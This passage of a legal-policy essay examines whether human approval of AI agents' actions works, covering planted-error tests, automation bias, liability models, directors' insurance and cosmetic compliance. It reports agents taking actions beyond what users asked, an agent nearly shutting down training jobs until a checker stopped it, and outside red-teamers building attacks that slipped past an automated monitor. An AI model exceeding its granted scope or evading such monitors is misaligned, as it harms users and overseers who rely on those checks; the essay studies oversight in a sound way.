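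- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but people rarely read them closely, and a convincing explanation can increase misplaced trust.
- Well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that current laws require oversight anyway, and that approvals from tired users are poor evidence that a system is aligned.

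The second reply has good support, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found much the same thing. The claim about lost skill is less secure because it relies on self-reports and on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, rather than on research that followed agents' reviewers for years. The decline in skill may not be inevitable either. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that reviewers get better when someone tells them what they missed, which doesn't happen at most companies.

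Setting an agent's limits in advance, which Baum and colleagues also favor, may also disappoint. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a simple version on 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided whether to approve each action blocked about 60% of the seven. Those who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked only about 40%.

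The rules did little because most of them only required the agent to ask the participant. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since one of the actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Still, a company that sets limits in advance should check how many of them stop the agent and how many only send the decision back to a busy employee.

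### Letting software do the checking

Anthropic's experiment suggests going further and taking people out of routine checking. Its automated checker blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the checker allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Inside the company, the checker also stopped Claude from shutting down training jobs running on hundreds of chips. OpenAI similarly uses a second agent to approve low-risk actions without interrupting the user.

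People can approve excessive actions even when an AI correctly refers those actions to them for review. In one part of Yan's experiment, an AI reviewer decided which actions needed human approval. It referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

Fagan expects owners to be able to delegate even the big-picture monitoring of some businesses to machines. A company's directors could make a similar argument about their duty of oversight, since nothing in the *Caremark* cases requires a person to check each transaction. Suppose the medical supplier plants 60 sham contracts, and its software catches 50 of them while its specialists catch 25. Directors who adopt the software and receive regular reports on its performance seem to make a better effort than directors who keep the specialists because human review looks more responsible.

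This argument is persuasive about individual checks, but someone still has to judge whether the company should rely on the software. A result from one task may not carry over to another. Anthropic's 89% was for clearly dangerous commands, whereas a sham consulting contract can look just like a real one. Anthropic learned about weaknesses in its checker from an outside safety company, Apollo Research, which designed attacks to get past it. The checker missed 12% of those attacks, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

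The agent and its checker may also fail together, particularly if they share a model or read the same misleading document. Automation bias may not be limited to humans. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether AI models that look for security flaws rely too much on their own software tools when those tools report no problems.

Baum and colleagues also point out that a manager can ask an employee whether she understands why a rule matters, and correct her if she doesn't, but an agent's answer to the same question doesn't guarantee how it will behave. Fagan similarly concedes that companies still need managers' discretion because some changes are impossible to foresee.

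The person who judges the software doesn't have to approve its individual decisions, but she does need to know the work. To write a realistic fake contract for a test, she has to know what a real one looks like. If people lose that skill, as Mitchell and colleagues worry they might, it could eventually become impossible to test the software properly.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. This advice seems odd unless people pay much more attention to a rare, important decision than to one of dozens of requests in an afternoon. They may well do so, but the experiment did not test it.

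### What a legal test could measure

A court or regulator would learn more from a reviewer's detection rate on planted errors than from her signature, if the company measures that rate under ordinary working conditions. If the medical supplier tested its accounts employee only in the first ten minutes of the day, it could miss the kind of decline that Anthropic found. The test should also count the genuine payments she refuses, because she could catch every error by refusing every payment.

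The number of decisions a reviewer must make also matters, and companies have to consider it together with the information they give her. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the short description took 16.3 seconds per decision, which would allow about 1,770 decisions in an eight-hour day. Those with the full log took 38.6 seconds, which would allow about 750. If a company gives a reviewer more information but just as many decisions, she may have to ignore what was added. This is one reason the speed of review was such strong evidence in the Cigna case.

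Reviewing only irreversible actions in advance can make the workload manageable. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, a person has to examine only eight in every 1,000 before they happen, and auditors can look for mistakes in the rest afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether the user can undo an action. Companies can also make more actions reversible, for example by holding every first payment to a doctor for two days. The difficulty is identifying which actions are irreversible. Sending a file to an approved auditor looks routine, but the disclosure can't be undone once the auditor has seen the data.

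These measurements can be made the same way whoever does the checking. A court could ask for the same detection rate from an employee, software or a combination of the two, and it could give a human's approval no credit if the reviewer would have approved almost any error.

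## Whether liability rules reward nominal approval

A company that knows how to make human review work may still choose nominal approval because it costs less. Its choice depends partly on how much it expects to pay after an accident and whether a log of approvals will reduce that amount.

### One company under three rules

Suppose the medical supplier sells nationwide, so a run of bad choices by its substitution agent could injure many patients and cause $50 million of harm. The supplier can pay for real review, in which pharmacists have the time, information, skill and authority to refuse a substitute. Real review costs $2 million a year and leaves a 4% yearly chance of the harm. Nominal approval costs $0.2 million a year and leaves a 10% yearly chance. These figures are invented.

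The expected harm is $2.0 million a year with real review (4% of $50 million) and $5.0 million with nominal approval. Counting everyone's losses, including the patients', real review costs $4.0 million a year and nominal approval costs $5.2 million, so real review is better by $1.2 million a year. Which one the supplier prefers depends on the liability rule it faces.

| Rule after an accident | Supplier's yearly cost with real review | Supplier's yearly cost with nominal approval | Cheaper for the supplier |
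|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier always pays in full | $2.0m + $2.0m = $4.0m | $0.2m + $5.0m = $5.2m | Real review |
| Any record of approval cuts the payment to 30% | $2.0m + $0.6m = $2.6m | $0.2m + $1.5m = $1.7m | Nominal approval |
| Only real review cuts the payment to 30% | $2.0m + $0.6m = $2.6m | $0.2m + $5.0m = $5.2m | Real review |

Real review always costs $1.8 million more to run than nominal approval. If the supplier pays in full, real review reduces its expected liability by $3.0 million, which more than covers the extra cost. If any approval record earns the discount, the saving shrinks to $0.9 million and nominal approval is cheaper overall. If only real review earns the discount, the saving grows to $4.4 million.

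A small cut in liability for the approval record alone would not remove the supplier's financial reason to carry out real review. As long as the supplier still pays at least 60% of the harm, real review saves it at least $1.8 million, which covers the extra cost.

Courts can't always tell real review from nominal approval, but they only need to do so often enough to make real review cheaper. Suppose courts give the discount to any company with an approval log unless they find that the approvals were nominal. If courts never detected nominal approval, it would cost $0.9 million less than real review. Certain detection would add $3.5 million to its expected cost. Real review therefore becomes cheaper once courts detect nominal approval more than about 26% of the time (0.9 divided by 3.5).

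Courts will also sometimes wrongly deny the discount to companies that reviewed properly. If this happens to one in five of them, real review costs $0.28 million more and the necessary detection rate rises to about 34%. That rate still seems achievable where doctors allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on each claim, as in the Cigna case. It would be harder to achieve where reviewers spend two minutes on each decision but can't see the relevant documents.

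### What the model leaves out

In the model, every injury leads to a payment, but in practice some patients never learn what hurt them and others don't sue. If fewer than 60% of injuries lead to a payment, nominal approval costs the supplier less than real review, even under the rule that the supplier pays in full. At 50%, for example, real review costs $3.0 million and nominal approval $2.7 million.

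The discount for real review works better when half of the harms go unpaid, because real review then costs $2.3 million and nominal approval still costs $2.7 million. But this rule compensates an injured patient for only 30% of the loss. Doubling the damages in successful cases would avoid that unfairness and give the supplier the same incentive as full payment every time, provided the supplier could afford to pay $100 million.

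The model also assumes that the supplier gains nothing from errors. That is reasonable for dangerous substitutes but wrong for kickbacks that bring in patients. If nominal approval lets through kickbacks that add more than $1.2 million a year to profits, the supplier does better with nominal approval even if it always pays in full for the harm.

A real company also has more than two options. It could restrict the agent or have software do some of the checking, and either might work better than both kinds of human approval. The most important omission, though, is that a company's decisions are made by executives and directors, who rarely pay the $50 million themselves.

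### Who paid Boeing's $237.5 million

To settle the shareholder lawsuit over the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's directors had to "cause their insurers" to pay the company $237.5 million, minus legal fees, according to Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action, Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* (2021). Carrier Management (2021) put the fees and expenses of the shareholders' lawyers at up to $29.7 million and noted that the directors admitted no wrongdoing.

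So Boeing received at least $207.8 million. The crashes had cost it more than $20 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *D&O policy responds to Boeing's 737 Max settlement* (2021), and it therefore recovered about 1% of its loss. Companies normally buy this insurance for their directors, so Boeing had also helped to fund its own recovery by paying premiums.

Insurance also appears to have funded other large settlements. The D&O Diary's *Walmart opioid related duty of oversight derivative suit settled for 123 million* (2024) reports that insurance apparently covered that whole settlement. Directors' insurance, not the executives themselves, is paying for Meta's $190 million settlement, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. In the suit over Wells Fargo's fake customer accounts, insurers agreed to pay the $240 million cash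 portion of the settlement (The D&O Diary's *Derivative settlements*).

Insurance matters in these cases because the company can do less than usual for its directors. Under section 145 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company can generally indemnify directors who acted in good faith, which means reimbursing their costs from a lawsuit. In a derivative suit, this covers their legal expenses but not the settlement, since the company would be paying itself. The same section lets the company buy insurance for losses it can't reimburse. Insurers call this "Side A" cover, and PropertyCasualty360's *Rising claim severity and insolvency driven litigation* (2026) explains that it also protects directors when the company is bankrupt and can't pay their lawyers.

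Insurance also encourages directors to settle. Business Law Today's *Delaware Continues Policyholder-Friendly Momentum on Key D&O Insurance Issues* says that Delaware allows insurance for fraud that has been alleged but not proved. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a final court ruling establishes it, so a director who loses at trial may also lose coverage. Blue Bell's leaders went to trial, and Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) contrasts them with the many companies whose insurers paid to settle oversight claims.

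Directors almost never pay with their own money. Shapira cites a 2006 study that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies paid from their own pockets. Large settlements have become more common since then, but the settlements above suggest that insurers still pay.

For the medical supplier's directors, the result is worse than in any row of the table. Shareholders must meet the demanding bad-faith test before there is anything to settle, and insurance then covers the settlement. If the directors expect to pay nothing with or without real review, it does not reduce their personal liability. It still adds $1.8 million a year to costs, which lowers profits and therefore the value of the directors' shares.

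There is still a good case for this insurance. Few directors could pay even a small part of $237.5 million, so without it the company would recover much less, and cautious people might refuse to serve on boards. An insurer could also charge more for weak review, but a higher premium would affect the directors only indirectly because the company pays it.

### The incentive not to know

A director who isn't worried about paying may still worry about being sued, and records of warnings make a suit easier. The medical supplier's own test, in which the accounts employee caught 9 of 60 planted errors, is such a record, and an officer can avoid creating one by not testing.

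In *Max Oversight Duties*, Shapira (2022) attributes directors' reluctance to ask questions partly to their pay, since those who hold a lot of stock benefit when a company puts profit ahead of safety.

Blue Bell's vice president of operations testified at trial that the company found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). The witness said that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and that the company sent the products out for sale. This was one witness's account, not a finding by the court. If it is accurate, the chief executive avoided a series of written test results four years before the fatal outbreak.

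A company may also protect its directors from the next suit by settling before anyone establishes the facts. Shareholders of the retailer J.C. Penney argued that a $50 million settlement over false price advertising should have alerted its directors to later violations. As Shapira recounts, the judge disagreed because the settled case was civil and the company had admitted nothing.

The two routes to Caremark liability are supposed to counter this incentive, but a board can avoid both by setting up a reporting system that counts as an effort at oversight but reveals too little to alert the board to problems. The medical supplier's board could probably do this with a quarterly report that counts approvals without testing them.

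The two routes to liability work fairly well for directors who are willing to act. They can commission thorough tests with little fear, since even a slow and partly unsuccessful response usually defeats a claim, and Zurn refused in 2026 to treat detailed reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Directors who don't intend to act are the ones whose behavior the law most needs to change, but they have an incentive to avoid thorough tests, because a thin report is legally safest for them.

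Shapira is more optimistic, arguing that directors increasingly face liability for what they should have known about the most critical risks. That looks too strong after the B. Riley ruling of March 2026, where Will insisted on actual knowledge. The ruling may also give lawyers a reason to recommend thin reports. In the AmerisourceBergen opioid litigation, a judge thought that three in-depth board reviews of the company's controls would not have been enough to defeat the claim, given everything else the shareholders alleged. Shapira also notes that many minor warnings can add up to a red flag.

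Shapira also worried that the 2021 Boeing decision might discourage companies from investing in improvements after an accident. A board that creates a safety committee after a crash draws attention to its earlier lack of one. The 2026 decision should ease that worry, because Boeing's reforms were the directors' best defense in the later case.

### Cosmetic compliance

The middle row of the table, where any record earns the discount, is close to what the law professor Kimberly Krawiec described in 2003 in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. She observed that many areas of American law reduce or remove a company's liability if it can show that it has an "effective" compliance program. But companies can easily copy the outward signs of an effective program, and courts and regulators struggle to judge, after something has gone wrong, whether a program ever worked.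 A company can therefore lower its liability without reducing misconduct.

The federal sentencing guidelines that Krawiec discusses offered companies a lighter sentence if they had a compliance program that was "reasonably designed, implemented, and enforced". Under the guidelines, failing to prevent the crime did not by itself make the program ineffective. That is fair, since good programs sometimes fail, but it means a judge has to look beyond the result, and the easiest things to look at are codes, training sessions and committees.

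Krawiec gives two reasons why a company might want a program that doesn't work. Breaking the law may be profitable if penalties are low or regulators miss most violations. Or managers may collect the benefits of misconduct while the company bears most of the losses. The second reason applies well to insured directors.

She also points out that honest companies that already prevent misconduct through their culture and pay must still buy the usual codes and training, in case an employee breaks the law and a court asks to see them. In the model, a supplier that already spends $2.0 million on real review might have to add $200,000 for certificates that catch nothing.

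Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that compliance programs reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they don't. She did not claim that they are useless or that most managers are insincere. She wrote about codes of conduct and company-wide programs, so her conclusion applies to approving individual AI actions only by analogy. The recent experiments with AI agents strengthen the analogy, because Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and each of those approvals would look normal in a log.

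More recent court rulings suggest that judges can sometimes see through a cosmetic program. Shapira thinks the distinction between cosmetic and genuine compliance explains Delaware's decisions better than any other, and the cases he discusses give judges several things to check:

- **Output.** AmerisourceBergen's controls flagged a minuscule number of suspicious opioid orders, and the judge thought no director acting in good faith could have believed they were working.
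- **Follow-up.** In a 2020 case about illegally repackaged cancer drugs, the board hired a law firm to investigate, but its minutes in later years never mentioned what the firm had found.
- **Resources.** Walmart adopted policies on opioids that sounded good, while its managers put more resources into cutting costs and gaining market share than into opioid controls.
- **Trend.** Safety violations at Massey Energy's mines increased after the directors learned about earlier ones.

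A Delaware judge wrote in 2022 that courts must look for "some indicia of effectiveness" in an oversight system, not only whether one exists. This goes further than Strine, who declined to examine effectiveness in the Blue Bell case. But the judge dismissed the claim, which concerned gas pipeline safety.

All of these checks would work on an AI agent's reviewer. A judge could ask how many payments she refused, what happened after each refusal, how much the company spent on her work compared with what it spent on the agent, and whether errors increased. Nobody knows whether courts would catch nominal approval this way often enough to reach the model's 26%. The successful cases involved terrible harm and, in Boeing's case, 630,000 pages of internal documents. A routine dispute over a bad payment would attract much less scrutiny.

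### Exposure as a penalty

Shapira argues that oversight suits matter even when insurance pays the settlement, because directors may still have to testify and insurance can't repair their reputations. In his view, Delaware law changes behavior mostly by exposing internal records, attracting press coverage and changing what lawyers tell their clients.

He points to press coverage of Boeing. A study of the ten months after the crashes found that mainstream media mostly repeated the company's account that the problem was a technical oddity and the pilots were partly to blame. After Zurn's 2021 opinion, reporters wrote about deeper problems and named individual directors. He sees the same pattern at Blue Bell, which at first controlled how the press described the listeria outbreak.

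Lawyers' advice changed too. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, which publishes law firms' memos, carried five posts on oversight duties in the ten years before the Blue Bell decision and 35 in the four years after it. Settlements can also provide for continued reporting. Carrier Management reports that Boeing agreed to publish yearly reports on safety improvements and to run an ombudsperson program for at least five years, through which employees who certify aircraft for the FAA could raise concerns.

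This reply is partly right. A director who faces days of questioning about unread reports has a reason to read them, whoever pays the settlement. But the number of memos measures lawyers' attention, not product safety. Shapira found that the memos mainly advised moving compliance up the board's agenda and documenting the discussions properly. A company could follow the first by improving its review, but it could follow the second more cheaply by improving its paperwork.

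Exposure also depends on public interest. Two plane crashes will always get coverage, but a medical supplier's approval screen probably won't unless a patient dies. Because Delaware narrowed shareholders' inspection rights in 2025, fewer of the candid emails that make such stories interesting will become public.

### Comparing four remedies

Planted-error tests would make nominal approval much easier to detect. If nominal approval catches 15% of errors, as the accounts employee did, the model's accident rates imply that real review catches about 66%. (Missing 85% of errors corresponds to a 10% chance of harm, so a 4% chance corresponds to missing 34%.) With only 20 planted errors and a pass mark of nine, a real reviewer would fail less than 2% of the time and a nominal one would pass about once in 800 tests. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and a company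 can make that false by planting easier ones. Under current law, the companies with the worst review also have the most reason not to test.

**An independent audit** addresses the first of these problems, because an outsider chooses the errors. Real review is only $1.2 million a year better than nominal approval once everyone's losses count, so an audit that cost more than that a year would waste money even if it worked perfectly. The auditor also needs some independence from the company that pays it. Kandi's auditor had no other clients and so lacked that independence. Outside compliance advisers rarely face liability when the programs they worked on fail, as Shapira notes, so they have little to lose by being lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor, or the law could make auditors liable for tests they knew were too easy.

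**A discount earned only by measured performance** does the most to counter the incentive not to know whether review works. The company would have to prove that its review worked, and a company with no test results would pay in full. In the model, ignorance would then cost the supplier $2.6 million a year more than real review. To keep companies from hiding bad results, a court should judge the review by its performance when the harm occurred. A supplier that failed a test in March and fixed the problem by June would then still get credit if harm occurred in July. The discount should apply to fines and not to patients' compensation, since an injured patient shouldn't receive less because the pharmacist was usually careful. Limiting the discount to fines weakens the incentive where fines are small.

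**Recovering executives' pay** penalizes the people who choose nominal approval. If the manager in charge of review receives 5% of what she saves, nominal approval might earn her $90,000 a year. With a 10% yearly chance of harm, the threat of losing one year's bonus costs her an expected $9,000 a year, so she would still choose nominal approval. The company would have to recover ten years of bonuses, or $900,000, to remove her gain, and twice that if it discovered what she had done only half the time. Holding back part of each bonus for several years would be more practical than trying to collect the money later.

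There is a precedent for barring companies from paying to insure executives against a loss of pay. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to recover certain incentive pay from executives after correcting their accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The company can't reimburse them or pay for insurance against the loss. The rule covers accounting errors, but a legislature could copy its design for unsafe review.

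These remedies work best together, because pay recovery and discounts depend on evidence of whether the review worked, and tests provide it. Prosecutors could start without new legislation, since they already ask whether compliance programs work in practice. Delaware is less likely to lead. Before the Blue Bell trial, the lawyer Frank Favia told Bloomberg Law that a decision friendly to boards could help the Court of Chancery compete with courts in Nevada and Texas, while one that made directors' jobs harder could hurt it.
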